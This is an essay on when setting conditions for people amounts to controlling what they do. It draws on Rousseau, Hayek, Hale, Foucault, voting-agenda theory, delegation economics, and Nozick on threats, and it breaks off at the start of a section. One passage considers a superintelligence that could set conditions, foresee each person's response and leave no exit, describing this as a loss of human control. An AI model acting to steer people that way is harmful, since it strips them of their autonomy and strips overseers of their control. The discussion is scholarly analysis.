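# Control over the conditions of activity and control over the activity itself

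## Setting conditions and directing actions

Control over another person's activity means deciding which action they perform, for instance by telling them what to do. One can also control the conditions of their activity by setting the rules, options, payments, information or resources within which they choose for themselves. Governments, employers, parents and shopkeepers set conditions for others every day, and people rarely think this amounts to deciding what those others do. Sometimes it comes very close, and philosophers and economists have long argued about when that happens.

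Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Émile* (1762) is a treatise on education that follows an imaginary boy and his tutor. In Book II, nobody makes Émile learn to read. He receives short notes inviting him to a dinner or a boating trip, but he can't always find someone to read them to him, so he misses an outing. Later he works out half of a note about going somewhere tomorrow to eat cream. He can't tell where or with whom, and he wants the cream badly enough to struggle through the rest. Rousseau expects him to read before he is ten, without any lessons he didn't ask for.

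Rousseau openly advises tutors to let the pupil always believe that he is the master, while the tutor is the master in fact. "There is no subjection so perfect," he writes, "as that which keeps the appearance of liberty." The boy should do only what he wants, but he should want only what the tutor wants him to do, and he should never take a step that the tutor hasn't foreseen.

Rousseau also thinks that orders are the weaker means of control. Each order starts a negotiation, even though the teacher who gives it thinks he is in charge, and the child learns to trade an hour of work for a week of indulgence. Orders also harm the child, because if the teacher always does the thinking, the pupil's own judgment becomes useless. So Émile's tutor gets more control than the ordinary schoolmaster and, if Rousseau is right, a more capable boy too. This combination makes the case hard, because Émile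 reasons for himself all day about a world that his tutor has arranged.

### What it takes to control someone

In *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. Under this definition the means don't matter, so a tutor who can reliably get a boy to read by making sure no one reads to him controls whether he reads just as much as one who could do it with a cane.

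For A to control B, A has to want something. A drought changes what a farmer plants but doesn't control him, because it has no preference about his crops. Rousseau similarly distinguished dependence on things from dependence on other people, and thought that only dependence on people injured freedom. The tutor in his *Emile* makes dependence on people look like dependence on things. B's normal states also have to be available more or less at A's choice, so someone who can wreck a car but can't steer it doesn't control it.

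John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in his *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) that Dennett never got concrete enough about the word "can". He pointed to an account that he and Patrick Hayes had published in 1969, which used systems of finite automata, simple machines that pass signals to one another. Automaton 1 can put automaton 3 into state 7 by time 10, even though it won't, if some sequence of signals along automaton 1's output lines would have that effect. To check, one replaces those outputs with signals from outside the system and works out what would follow from each sequence. What automaton 1 will in fact send doesn't affect the result. By the same reasoning, a tutor who lets his pupil dig in the mud all afternoon hasn't given up any control if he could have had the pupil do something else.

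Control is also more than causation. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, separates the two by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but cannot change it after letting go, whereas someone flying a model aircraft by radio can keep correcting its course. A lawgiver who writes a constitution and then dies is more like the thrower.

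Émile's efforts in reading count for little against the tutor's control. Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, quotes MacKay's formula from the 1960s that the input to a control system determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. A hand on a tap works like this, and so does a note about cream. The tutor can therefore supply the form of Émile's activity even though the boy supplies the energy.

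### Whose options and whose reasons

Émile's case requires a distinction between freedom and autonomy. Freedom concerns which options are open to a person. Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own reasons, among options worth choosing from. A prisoner who knows exactly what he would do outside has very little freedom, but his plans are his own. Émile can run about as he likes, but his autonomy is in doubt because of questions about where his wants came from.

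*Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* draws a distinction that fits Émile well. A person has positive control over their goals if they have the general ability to form and update those goals in light of their moral understanding, and to act accordingly. They have negative control if nobody else has the capacity to decide arbitrarily what their goals will be. If someone else has that capacity, the person lacks negative control, whether the other forces a goal on them or allows them to keep the one they have. Émile's positive control may well be growing, if his education works as Rousseau says, but he has no negative control, even when the tutor is happy with Émile's decisions.

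Dennett would probably say that this lack is the one to worry about. The writer Sam Harris remarked that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but he takes loving your strings to include protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping your thinking private. Émile has no such privacy. Rousseau sees it as one advantage of the method that a boy whom nobody thwarts has nothing to hide, so the tutor can study him at leisure.

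### A model with three conditions

An invented case helps show which kind of control such a tutor has and which he might lack. A controller (whoever sets the conditions, whether a state, a firm, a designer, a god or a machine) puts a person under one of three conditions, and the person then does as they like. They take up farming under conditions 1 and 2, and music under condition 3. The person is capable of a life of study, but none of the conditions leads to it.

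The controller's reach is the set of actions it can bring about by choosing among the conditions open to it. In the invented case, the reach is farming and music. Three conditions yield only two activities, and a fourth that also led to farming would not extend the reach, so the number of conditions is a poor measure of control. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* uses a closely related measure for networks of on-off variables, some of which an outside party can flip. The network is controllable if every configuration is reachable from every other one. Where it isn't, the share of configurations that are reachable shows how much control the outside party can exert. In the invented case, the corresponding share is two of the three activities. None of the three conditions leads to study, which is one of the person's normal states, so the controller falls short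 of full control in Dennett's sense.

Reach is only what the controller could bring about. Whether it succeeds depends on what it knows. Joshua Shepherd's *The contours of control*, which is about agents carrying out their own intentions, measures control as a success rate over a large and well-chosen set of circumstances that might have obtained. The same idea carries over to a controller with an aim for someone else:

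| What the controller wants | Success if it knows the responses | Success if it picks blindly |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | always | 2 times in 3 |
| Music | always | 1 time in 3 |
| Study | never | never |

A controller who only partly knows which conditions lead to which activities has partial control over the activity. For example, a controller who wants music, but knows only that condition 1 leads to farming, has to guess between the other two conditions and gets music half the time.

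The success rate for blind farming, two times in three, is weak evidence of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably, where the reliability is not due to chance alone. If all three conditions led to farming, a controller who wanted farming would get it every time without controlling anything, just as nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it. Two times in three is a milder case, because most of the success comes from the person's leaning towards farming.

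How close control over conditions comes to control over activity then depends on four questions.

Laws, prices and the layout of a form can each add a condition that leads to a new action. Covertly shaping what a person wants can do the same, and Émile's tutor might eventually add study to the table this way.

Control over the activity depends partly on how well the controller foresees the person's responses. A controller who wants music gets it one time in three without knowing how the person will respond, and every time with that knowledge, though the conditions and the person are the same. Perfect prediction is the limiting case, and Rousseau plainly wants his tutor to come close to it.

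A controller that lacks foresight can make up for it by correcting mistakes, if they do little harm and there is time. Suppose the blind controller can watch what happens and switch to a condition it hasn't tried. It then gets music within two attempts two times in three, and always within three attempts. A stronger form of correction is a backstop, a standing power to override an action or repair its result. Rousseau describes using one on another pupil, a spoiled boy who insisted on walks whenever his tutor was busy. One day Rousseau refused, and let him go out alone. The footman had instructions not to accompany him, and a friend of Rousseau's secretly followed the boy through the streets. The boy chose to go, but Rousseau was ready to undo almost anything that could have come of his choice.

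Finally, a controller's power over what a person does depends on whether the person can exit, which means leaving the controller's conditions for others that the same controller does not set. Suppose a neighbour offers the person a life that they like better than condition 3 but less than conditions 1 and 2. If the controller picks condition 3, the person now leaves instead of becoming a musician. The controller can no longer bring about music, although it can still set all three conditions and knows as much as before. Émile cannot leave, because he is a child in the care of the man who arranges his world.

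### One person's act and the number who act

The table covers one person, but most controllers deal with thousands and often don't care which of them does what. Suppose that 900 people live under condition 3, and that each independently has a one in three chance of taking up music. The controller can't predict whether any particular person will play, but it can count on about 300 musicians, give or take about 14 (one standard deviation). It might be able to raise or lower that total at will by switching conditions. This is aggregate control, meaning control over how many people act in a certain way. It can be very tight even when control over each individual is loose. Chin and colleagues make the related point that someone who loses control at a lower, less crucial level need not have lost it at a higher one.

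One of their cases is a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time and cheaply, and sets its drivers' routes. The drivers have their own goals, such as how to drive a given route and how to hand over each parcel, and the company succeeds only if those goals align well enough with its own. Company and driver can both be in control, at different levels. Asking whether a company or a government is in control must therefore specify what it controls and at which level.

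Some social theorists would resist calling any of this control. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that an outsider can only perturb a social system, not command it, and does better to watch how it works and shape its conditions than to issue instructions. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions is very close to what they mean by control when the person doing it understands the system well enough to get the desired result reliably, and that the disagreement is partly one of framing. The reply seems right about totals, but it leaves open how much the controller has decided for any one person, which is usually what matters to that person. A driver has little reason to mind that the company can predict how many parcels will be delivered on Tuesday, but more reason to mind if it can decide what she does at every junction.

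Existing states and firms can influence totals, but they know too little about most people to control what each individual does, and this protects people. That is one reason to ask whether setting conditions would amount to directing actions if it were done by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might be able to choose from a very wide range of conditions, foresee how each person would respond, and correct any results it disliked, and people might have nowhere to move beyond its reach. Chin and colleagues note that most discussion of losing control to AI concerns people's failure to constrain what the AI does. They ask instead what goals people would still be able to set and achieve, an approach that requires examining well-behaved systems too. Some proposals for life under a superintelligence have it look after the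 conditions and leave people to do as they like, which is much how Émile would have described his own life.

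## General rules: how states and markets frame what people do

Unlike Émile's tutor, who knew his pupil well, a legislature makes laws for millions of strangers. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek thought that its ignorance of them helped to keep them free. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) contrasted a government that publishes a highway code with one that orders people where to go. The code sets which side of the road to drive on, and drivers use that information to get wherever they were already going.

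Imagine instead a dispatcher who radios each car its route, turn by turn. The dispatcher can send any car anywhere on the map, but has to know where every car is and decide where it should end up. People who write a traffic code don't need to do either. Whether they choose the left or the right makes almost no difference to where anyone ends up, so someone who can choose only between those two codes can't control drivers' destinations.

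### The lawmaker's ignorance

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek turned the comparison into a theory of when law coerces. On his account, someone coerces me by threatening harm so that doing what they want becomes my least painful option. I still choose, but I can't use what I know for my own aims.

Hayek put commands and laws at opposite ends of a scale. The head of a household might dictate every detail of the servants' work, so that they contribute neither knowledge nor aims of their own. He might give standing instructions and let them fill in the details. Or he might set rules for how they may use certain times and things, and let them pursue their own ends within those rules. Toward the law end of the scale, the person who acts decides more of what to do.

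Hayek thought a general law affects people much as a law of nature does. A man who lights a bonfire on his living-room floor will burn his house down, and if he sets fire to his neighbour's house he will go to jail. He can plan around both facts. The lawmakers who banned arson didn't know this man existed, so they can't have decided what he should do. The judge who applies the law has no choice about the result either. Hayek concluded that someone who obeys such a law isn't subject to another person's will.

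The argument depends on lawmakers being unable to foresee which people and cases the law will affect. Hayek himself said that once a lawgiver foresees the particular effects, the law becomes an instrument that he uses on people for his own ends. He thought that being impartial means having no answer to certain questions, the kind that people settle by tossing a coin. A government that knows what each option would do to each person cannot avoid having an answer, so a rule-maker who could foresee everything could not use this argument.

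But lawmakers can dictate what people do without knowing who they are. Suppose a law required every car owner to drive to the beet fields at eight o'clock each morning in October. Parliament could publish it years ahead and apply it to ministers too, and it would still determine where every car owner went. Hayek could object that good general rules are mostly prohibitions and leave many actions open. He also expected that lawmakers bound by their own rules would forbid little that people reasonably want to do. He acknowledged that religious majorities were an exception, and that conscription is severe coercion while it lasts, even if people can plan the rest of their lives around a predictable term of service.

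Knowing a rule's effects doesn't always turn it into a command, either. A council may approve a bridge knowing that it will put the one local ferryman out of work, without deciding what he should do next. Hayek accepted that factory laws and building regulations can have short-run effects on known people, as long as those effects don't guide the choice of rule. The test in these cases is whether the lawmaker aims the rule at someone. Ignorance is a good safeguard because a lawmaker who can't tell whom a rule will affect can't aim it, so people don't have to trust his motives, as they do when he can tell.

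### Property and the need to eat

Long before Hayek wrote, Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, had challenged the idea that a market's background rules leave people uncoerced. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviews a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and, with some exceptions, to leave industry alone. Hale argued that when a government protects property, it forces everyone except the owner not to use it, even peacefully, unless the owner consents.

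Hale then considered a person who owns nothing. No law forbids this person to eat, but the law forbids them to eat any existing food without its owner's consent. Growing food takes land and making goods to sell takes equipment, and all of these have owners too. Owners will give their consent for money, but the person can get money only by selling their labour. Hale concluded that property law coerces such people into working for property owners.

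Property law affects the terms as well. Suppose a labourer can produce ten sacks of grain a week on a landowner's fields and needs four to live. If she has no land and nobody else is hiring, the landowner can hire her for four sacks. If the law lets her use a common where she could grow six sacks with the same effort, he has to offer at least six. A rival landowner might bid her wage up towards ten. Nobody orders her to do anything in any of these cases, and the lawmakers may not know she exists.

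Hale wrote that employers pay the part of a wage above bare subsistence out of generosity or out of fear that workers will go elsewhere or stop working. Workers therefore coerce employers too, and an income is what people collect for not using their coercive weapons. A legislature that closes the common weakens one of the labourer's weapons. It might also be able to predict that many more people will look for wage work, which gives it some aggregate control, but it hasn't settled which landowner any of them will work for.

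Hayek cited Hale's article in a footnote about what he regarded as abuse of the word "coercion". In his view, someone isn't coerced when they take a miserable job from the only employer willing to hire them because they would otherwise starve, provided that nobody caused their plight in order to make them serve his own ends.

This relies on a difference between threatening harm and declining to help, which Hale had already questioned. He imagined a motorist who tells a pedestrian that, for a thousand dollars, he will take care to steer around him. The motorist is offering to do something useful, but most people would call it a threat because he already has a duty to steer. Whether an owner who keeps food from a hungry person is making a threat or refusing a favour likewise depends on what duties owners have, which is the question in dispute. Hayek partly agreed. He wrote that one can't define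 coercion as the infringement of rights, because rights are among the arrangements people make to prevent it. Hale's argument seems stronger than Hayek's.

### What Hayek and Hale can grant each other

Hayek could accept much of what Hale described without calling it coercion. He denied that any particular version of property rights was natural, and thought that people had to learn from experience which version worked best. He also granted that the rule of law produces economic inequality, and claimed only that nobody designs the inequality to affect particular people in particular ways.

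Hale could accept that a market doesn't work like the dispatcher. He wrote in *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty* that the government in a free economy didn't assign people their parts in production or their rations of coffee, but that the process involved more coercion than people generally realised. He also didn't think that calling an arrangement coercive condemned it. Traffic police, for example, constrain drivers but leave them better able to get about. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay on what critics get wrong about capitalism, progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari use Hale's argument to indict capitalism. The argument can't do that by itself, because Hale thought the alternatives were coercive too.

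Hale and Hayek still disagree about concentrated control. Hale held that transferring control of a plant from its owner to public officials, or to an organisation that the workers elect, would only change who exercises the constraint. Hayek thought it mattered a great deal whether a single body controlled all the plants. Hale's own account of wages supports Hayek here. If workers get more than subsistence partly because they can threaten to work elsewhere, that threat is much weaker against a single owner of every plant. Workers who elect the management gain a vote in exchange, but one vote among thousands won't do much for a worker whose demands are unpopular.

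### Governing and controlling

In *The Subject and Power*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1982) defines power as action that structures the field of other people's possible actions, which avoids the dispute over coercion. The definition covers the highway code, property law, the dispatcher and Émile's tutor. It's unclear whether it leaves any difference between governing people and controlling them.

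Foucault argues that power has limits. Relations of power need points at which people can refuse to submit, and these points give them means of escape. Trying to stamp out all refusal may make the other party totally impotent, and power has then reached its limit. Power also reaches a limit when those who hold it can no longer bring about actions by calculation and have to react to them afterwards.

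A means of escape distinguishes governing someone from putting them in chains. Émile is a harder case because he is free to leave his note unread, but the tutor has arranged things so that he won't want to. If the means of escape only has to exist, the tutor is governing him. But if governing also requires that people sometimes use it in ways the person in power didn't expect, the tutor comes much closer to controlling him. The second reading is more useful because it allows for degrees, depending on how often those in charge have to react to something they hadn't calculated. Those who write a highway code know little about where people will drive tomorrow, whereas Rousseau hoped that Émile would never surprise his tutor.

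Those in charge may also make calculations about a whole population. Newheiser, in *Foucault, Gary Becker and the Critique of Neoliberalism*, reads Foucault's 1979 lectures as an attack on the neoliberal claim to preserve individual liberty. The Chicago economist Gary Becker preferred indirect intervention, and Newheiser argues that his work exemplifies a form of power that uses statistics to act on the behaviour of populations. That seems a fair reason not to assume that indirect intervention is harmless. But changing the statistics for a population shows control only over the aggregate, not over what each person does.

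### Many suppliers and one

In a town with forty bakers, the price of bread seems like a fact about the town, but if there were only one baker, the same price would be something he charges. A plausible explanation is that each of the forty can withhold only his own bread, and none can impose special terms on a customer who can buy next door. Hayek added that sellers usually care little about what their customers do with the goods. If they sold only to people whose purposes they approved of, everyone would depend heavily on everyone else's beliefs.

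A sole supplier controls people only if they can't do without what it supplies. Hayek gave the example of a famous artist who will paint a portrait only for a very high fee. Nobody else can supply that artist's portraits, but people can live without them. The owner of a spring in an oasis does gain control if the only other spring dries up after people have settled there, because they must then do whatever he demands, even if he uses no violence. Hayek said much the same of a state that is the only employer, and quoted Trotsky's remark that opposition there means slow starvation. A critic in Mises Daily complained that Hayek's idea of coercion was so broad that it included a nagging spouse, whom the other partner is free to leave. The settlers are less free to leave, because they would have to find water elsewhere.

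Hayek's remedy was to make the owner charge everyone the same price. The owner can then no longer demand that one settler marry his son and another keep quiet about his cheating, as he could when he set different terms for each person. But suppose each settler can earn ten coins a day, and a day's water costs nine. Every settler still spends nine-tenths of the working day earning the price of water, so the owner still largely decides how much of the day they have for anything else.

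Suppose each of the forty bakers, for his own reasons, refuses to serve a certain stranger. No baker could keep bread from him single-handedly, and they haven't agreed on anything, but he goes as hungry as if one man had ordered it. Hale's landless worker is in much the same position, because each owner has his own reasons for not giving food away. So if nobody can withhold the conditions or aim them at a particular person, no supplier controls that person. But a market with many suppliers, like a drought, can still leave someone only one way to live.

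The forty bakers also trade under one legislature, the town's only supplier of property law. It could take away one baker's right to own an oven, and competition among bakers wouldn't stop it. The general rules Hayek demands protect that baker from being singled out, just as the uniform price protects a settler from special demands. But the legislature still chooses the terms on which everyone without property has to look for work.

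## Limiting the options

A legislature that closes common land takes away one way of living and leaves people to choose among the rest. Controllers of all kinds can limit options like this. Some can get almost any result by deciding which options people choose between, and in what order, without threatening anyone or changing what anyone wants.

### The order of the votes

Suppose a committee of three has to decide what to build on an empty site: allotments, a basketball court or a car park. Maya ranks them in that order. Tom ranks the court first, then the car park, then the allotments. Lena ranks the car park first, then the allotments, then the court. The chair, who has no vote, asks the committee to choose between two of the options, and then between the winner and the third.

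Maya and Lena prefer the allotments to the court. Maya and Tom prefer the court to the car park, and Tom and Lena prefer the car park to the allotments. Each person's ranking is orderly, but the majority's preferences go round in a circle, which political scientists call a voting cycle. Whichever option the chair holds back until the end wins:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
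| Court against car park | Court | Allotments against court | Allotments |
| Allotments against car park | Car park | Court against car park | Court |
| Allotments against court | Allotments | Car park against allotments | Car park |

Everyone votes freely for the option they like better. The chair controls what the committee decides without controlling how anyone votes. She doesn't have to know who prefers what, only that there is a cycle and that people will vote sincerely.

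If the voters look ahead, the chair needs to know more. Suppose she wants the allotments and holds them back for the second vote. Tom, who likes the allotments least, can see that they would beat the court, so he votes for the car park in the first vote. The car park wins and then beats the allotments. A chair who expected this would hold back the court instead. Lena would then see that if the car park won the first vote, it would lose to the court, her last choice. She would vote with Maya for the allotments, which would win and then beat the court.

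Foresight doesn't protect this committee, but it helps in many larger cases. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a considerable body of theory in which an agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters but much less over strategic ones. That theory covered only one type of agenda, though, and Congress often uses others. Agendas have more influence on the outcome, even with strategic voters, when the setter can use every type that common parliamentary practice allows.

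### How far a majority can be led

Cycles don't always arise. If a committee is choosing only the size of a budget, and each member likes a figure less the further it is from their own favourite, then the middle member's favourite beats every other figure. Once that figure is on the agenda, it wins whatever the order of the votes, so a chair who dislikes it has to keep it off.

When voters have two or more things to decide, such as spending on schools and roads, usually no option beats all the others. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) assumes that each voter has an ideal combination, prefers whatever is closer to it, and votes sincerely. It proves that if every combination loses to some other, a series of majority votes can lead from any combination to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in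 Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this to almost any two combinations under weaker assumptions. Voters' preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in policy don't cause jumps in how much people like it, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally.

A series of votes can even lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than the starting point. Suppose Maya, Tom and Lena have 30 coins each and can change these amounts by majority vote. A chair first proposes nothing for Maya and 45 each for Tom and Lena, who vote for it. She then proposes 9 for Maya, nothing for Tom and 46 for Lena, and Maya and Lena vote for that. Finally, she proposes 10 each, which Maya and Tom support. After three sincere majority votes, everyone has lost 20 coins and the chair can pocket 60.

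She also has to be able to close the meeting at that point, because a proposal to go back to 30 each would pass unanimously. Real voters would probably also have noticed where the votes were leading. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed that even in McKelvey's kind of model it is much easier to move the outcome towards the centre of opinion than away from it, and concluded that plausible agendas will probably end somewhere in the middle. The theorem covers the outcomes a setter can reach if she can hold as many votes as she likes on whatever she likes, which few chairs can do.

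### The flying club

In 1977, Michael Levine and Charles Plott described how they had tried agenda control on a real group, a large flying club they belonged to that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was going to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They split the decision into a series of questions, and the club ended up with the fleet they wanted.

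Splitting up a decision can work even when there is no cycle. Suppose four members of a nine-member club want a mixture of small and large planes, three want only small ones and two want only large ones. The mixture is the second choice of everyone who wants planes of one size, and those who want the mixture prefer small planes to large ones. The mixture would beat small planes by six votes to three and large planes by seven to two. But if the chair first asks whether all the planes should be the same size, and members vote according to their favourite fleet, five say yes and four say no. Small planes then beat large ones by seven to two, even though a majority preferred the mixture to either.

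Plott and Levine followed up the club's decision by having laboratory committees vote under agendas designed to produce particular winners. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, a group's decision can apparently be controlled through the agenda alone. They didn't yet know how wide that range was or exactly why agenda control worked. The club alone is weak evidence because it met only once and the meeting can't be rerun with a different agenda. Laboratory committees allow that comparison, although volunteers who have just met may be easier to lead than pilots who have argued about aircraft for months.

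### How much discretion a controller will leave

An agenda setter wants a particular result, but many controllers want whatever suits the circumstances, which the people they direct know better than they do. Kleiner mentions firms whose managers choose how much to invest, and regulators who let a monopolist choose its prices. Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal who can't observe some fact decides which actions to permit. An agent who can observe it, but has somewhat different aims, then chooses among the permitted actions. In the standard version, the principal can't use payments to influence the choice.

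Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977. To work through his leading example, suppose a firm has a building that needs repairs costing between nothing and a million pounds, with every figure equally likely. The true cost, in millions, is called the state. The firm wants to spend exactly that much. The manager knows the state and wants to spend a fixed amount *b* more, perhaps because he likes a smart office. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what the manager spends and what that side wanted.

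The firm's best rule is to let the manager spend what he likes up to a cap of 1 − *b*. With any cap *c*, the manager will spend the full amount whenever the state is above *c* − *b*. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains that the best cap is therefore the one that suits the firm on average across those states. Those states are spread evenly between *c* − *b* and 1, so their average is the midpoint. Setting *c* equal to that average gives 1 − *b*.

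If *b* is 0.1, the cap is 0.9, or £900,000. It binds when the state is above 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. The rest of the time the manager overspends by 0.1, which gives the firm a loss of 0.01. When the cap binds, he may spend too much or too little, but never by more than 0.1. The firm's expected loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.0087. With no cap it would be 0.01. If the firm didn't delegate, its best fixed sum would be £500,000, with an expected loss of about 0.083.

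| Manager's bias *b* | Best cap | How often it binds | Firm's loss with the cap | Firm's loss with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | always | 0.083 | 0.25 |

When the bias is small, nearly all of the firm's gain comes from letting the manager decide rather than from the cap. When the bias is 0.3, letting him choose freely is slightly worse for the firm than a fixed sum, but letting him choose up to a cap is much better than either. From 0.5 upwards, the firm does best to permit only half a million, which makes no use of the manager's knowledge.

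In each of these cases, the firm could have dictated any sum from nothing to a million by permitting only that sum. Yet it lets a manager with a small bias choose freely four times in five. A controller acting entirely for its own benefit will therefore leave people a good deal of discretion if they know something it doesn't and want roughly what it wants. If it already knew the state, it would permit only one sum.

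Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, studied a much wider range of preferences and found that it is still best to permit an unbroken range of actions when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, considered a principal who is unsure about preferences and judges each rule by how badly it might turn out. An unbroken range is then always best if the action is a single number. Some kinds of uncertainty also justify permitting actions that the principal would not want in any state, so not knowing what people want can be another reason to give them more freedom.

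In other cases the principal does better to remove options from the middle. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) gives the example of a jury that suspects murder but isn't sure, and is tempted to compromise by convicting of manslaughter. The judge tells the jurors that they may not do this if they believe the defendant definitely didn't commit manslaughter, so they have to acquit unless the evidence proves murder. The paper also shows that when only a few states are possible, the agent never gets exactly what they want. In Holmström's version a more biased agent always gets a shorter range, but with few states a small increase in bias usually just shifts every permitted action upwards.

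Ball and Gao found another use for a gap. Suppose the manager has to inspect the building to learn what the repairs will cost, and inspecting takes effort. If he doesn't inspect it, he'll guess that they need £500,000 and ask for £600,000. The firm can forbid sums close to £600,000, so that a manager who hasn't inspected the building has to ask for a sum he thinks too high or too low. This makes inspecting worth more to him. Ball and Gao proved that a gap like this, together with a cap, is the best rule when the bias is small enough. By removing the option people would choose if they didn't do the work, a controller can get them to do work that it can't observe and hasn't ordered.

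### Enough options, or more of them

The firm chose the manager's options to suit itself, but they might still be good for him or for anyone else in his position. Philosophers disagree about how to tell. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to use them, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He tested the idea on two imaginary people.

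Raz used two examples to argue that people can make choices all day long without having autonomous lives. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food, but none of his choices matters much. He can decide whether to eat now or later, whether to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. All her choices are matters of life and death, and staying alive takes so much strength and ingenuity that she never gets to think about anything else. An adequate range of options includes decisions that shape a life as well as small everyday ones, and the options have to differ from one another. Raz thought that hundreds of identical houses offered less of a choice than a town flat and a suburban house.

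No one controls either of these people, just as no one controls a farmer in a drought, so people can lack autonomy without anyone having control over what they do.

Ian Carter defended a rival view in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), that a person's overall freedom depends on how much they can do, whether or not the particular options are worth having. He held this partly because he thought freedom has value beyond that of the specific things it lets us do. We don't know in advance which options we will want, so it's worth having some that look useless today. On this view, the cap on repairs reduces the manager's freedom even in years when he wouldn't have spent more.

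Carter would agree that the Man in the Pit has very little freedom. On Carter's measure, which counts combinations of actions, the Hounded Woman has less freedom than her ability to run anywhere on the island suggests. The animal removes every combination that begins with ignoring it, so she can't spend an afternoon fishing and also be alive that evening. She may still have more freedom than the man, which seems right, though it would seem wrong to say she has more autonomy. Raz and Carter are largely measuring different things, so Carter can accept that she has no life of her own and still insist that she can do more than the man can.

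Neither measure shows how much control someone has. Suppose a person ranks twenty ways of life, and the ranking doesn't change when options are removed. A controller who knows the ranking can get the person to live their second choice by closing only the first. Nineteen options remain, which Carter would count as nearly as much freedom as before and Raz would probably call adequate, yet the controller has determined how the person lives. To get them to live their twentieth choice, the controller would have to close the other nineteen.

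So a requirement to leave options open limits how far down the ranking a controller can push someone. If ten of the twenty must stay open, the person will never end up with worse than their eleventh choice. The controller could try to get round this by dividing the farming option into ten nearly identical farms and closing everything else. That would satisfy a rule that only counted options, but it would fail Raz's test, because ten farms offer hardly more variety than one.

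## Payments and penalties

A rule that ten of twenty ways of life must stay open limits a controller who can only close options. But a controller with enough money can leave all twenty open and still pay a person to live the one they rank last. Penalties can do the same, often at much less cost to the controller.

### Changing the price of an option

Suppose a month of farming is worth 100 coins to someone, all things considered, and a month of music is worth 60. A controller who wants them to play music could ban farming, charge them 50 coins to farm, or pay them 50 coins to play. They will take up music in all three cases, so the controller has the same control over what they do. But the payment raises the value of their month from 100 coins to 110, while the ban and the charge lower it to 60.

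Under a price, unlike a ban, people who care enough about an activity can continue it. Someone who values farming at 150 coins will keep farming and either pay the charge or turn down the payment. A controller who doesn't know how much people care can't predict whose behavior a price will change. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines when a planner facing similar uncertainty should fix quantities instead. People also need enough money to pay a charge, so a charge of 50 coins amounts to a ban for a farmer who has only 20.

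Penalties are cheap because a controller doesn't have to impose them when the threat works. A controller with 500 coins a month can pay ten people to play music, but it can threaten thousands with a penalty and spend nothing if they all give in.

### Threats and offers

In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick tried to explain why threats usually make people's actions less free and offers usually don't. On his account, one person coerces another into not doing something by threatening a consequence that makes doing it substantially less attractive, provided the threat is meant to stop them and does. Most later writers seem either to have agreed with this framework or to have responded to it, according to E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*

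Threats and offers both change the consequences of what someone does. For Nozick, a threat makes those consequences worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes them better. "Normal and expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what people owe one another.

Nozick imagined a slave-owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner says he won't beat the slave tomorrow if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since the slave was going to be beaten anyway, but a threat if the baseline is what the owner owes him, since he shouldn't be beaten at all. Nozick thought that when the two baselines lead to different answers, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

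This rule doesn't always favour morality. Suppose a drug dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now refuses to sell unless the addict also does an unpleasant task. Morally, the dealer should supply nothing. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick counts the new condition as a threat too. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* criticises him for shifting from one framework to another.

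Each baseline has a problem. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than usual, but he is only making them a poorer offer. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout that shares Nozick's title, credits this objection to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed asking what would happen without the other party's contribution. By this test, the slave-owner is making a threat because nobody would beat the slave without him, while the merchant is making an offer because customers wouldn't otherwise get his goods at all.

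Judging coercion by what is owed causes a problem, because people usually want to know whether an arrangement is coercive in order to decide whether it is wrong. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* points out that both sides in the argument over capitalism treat coercion this way. As with Hale's motorist, calling a wage offer coercive adds little if they must first agree on what employers owe workers.

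### Power without coercion

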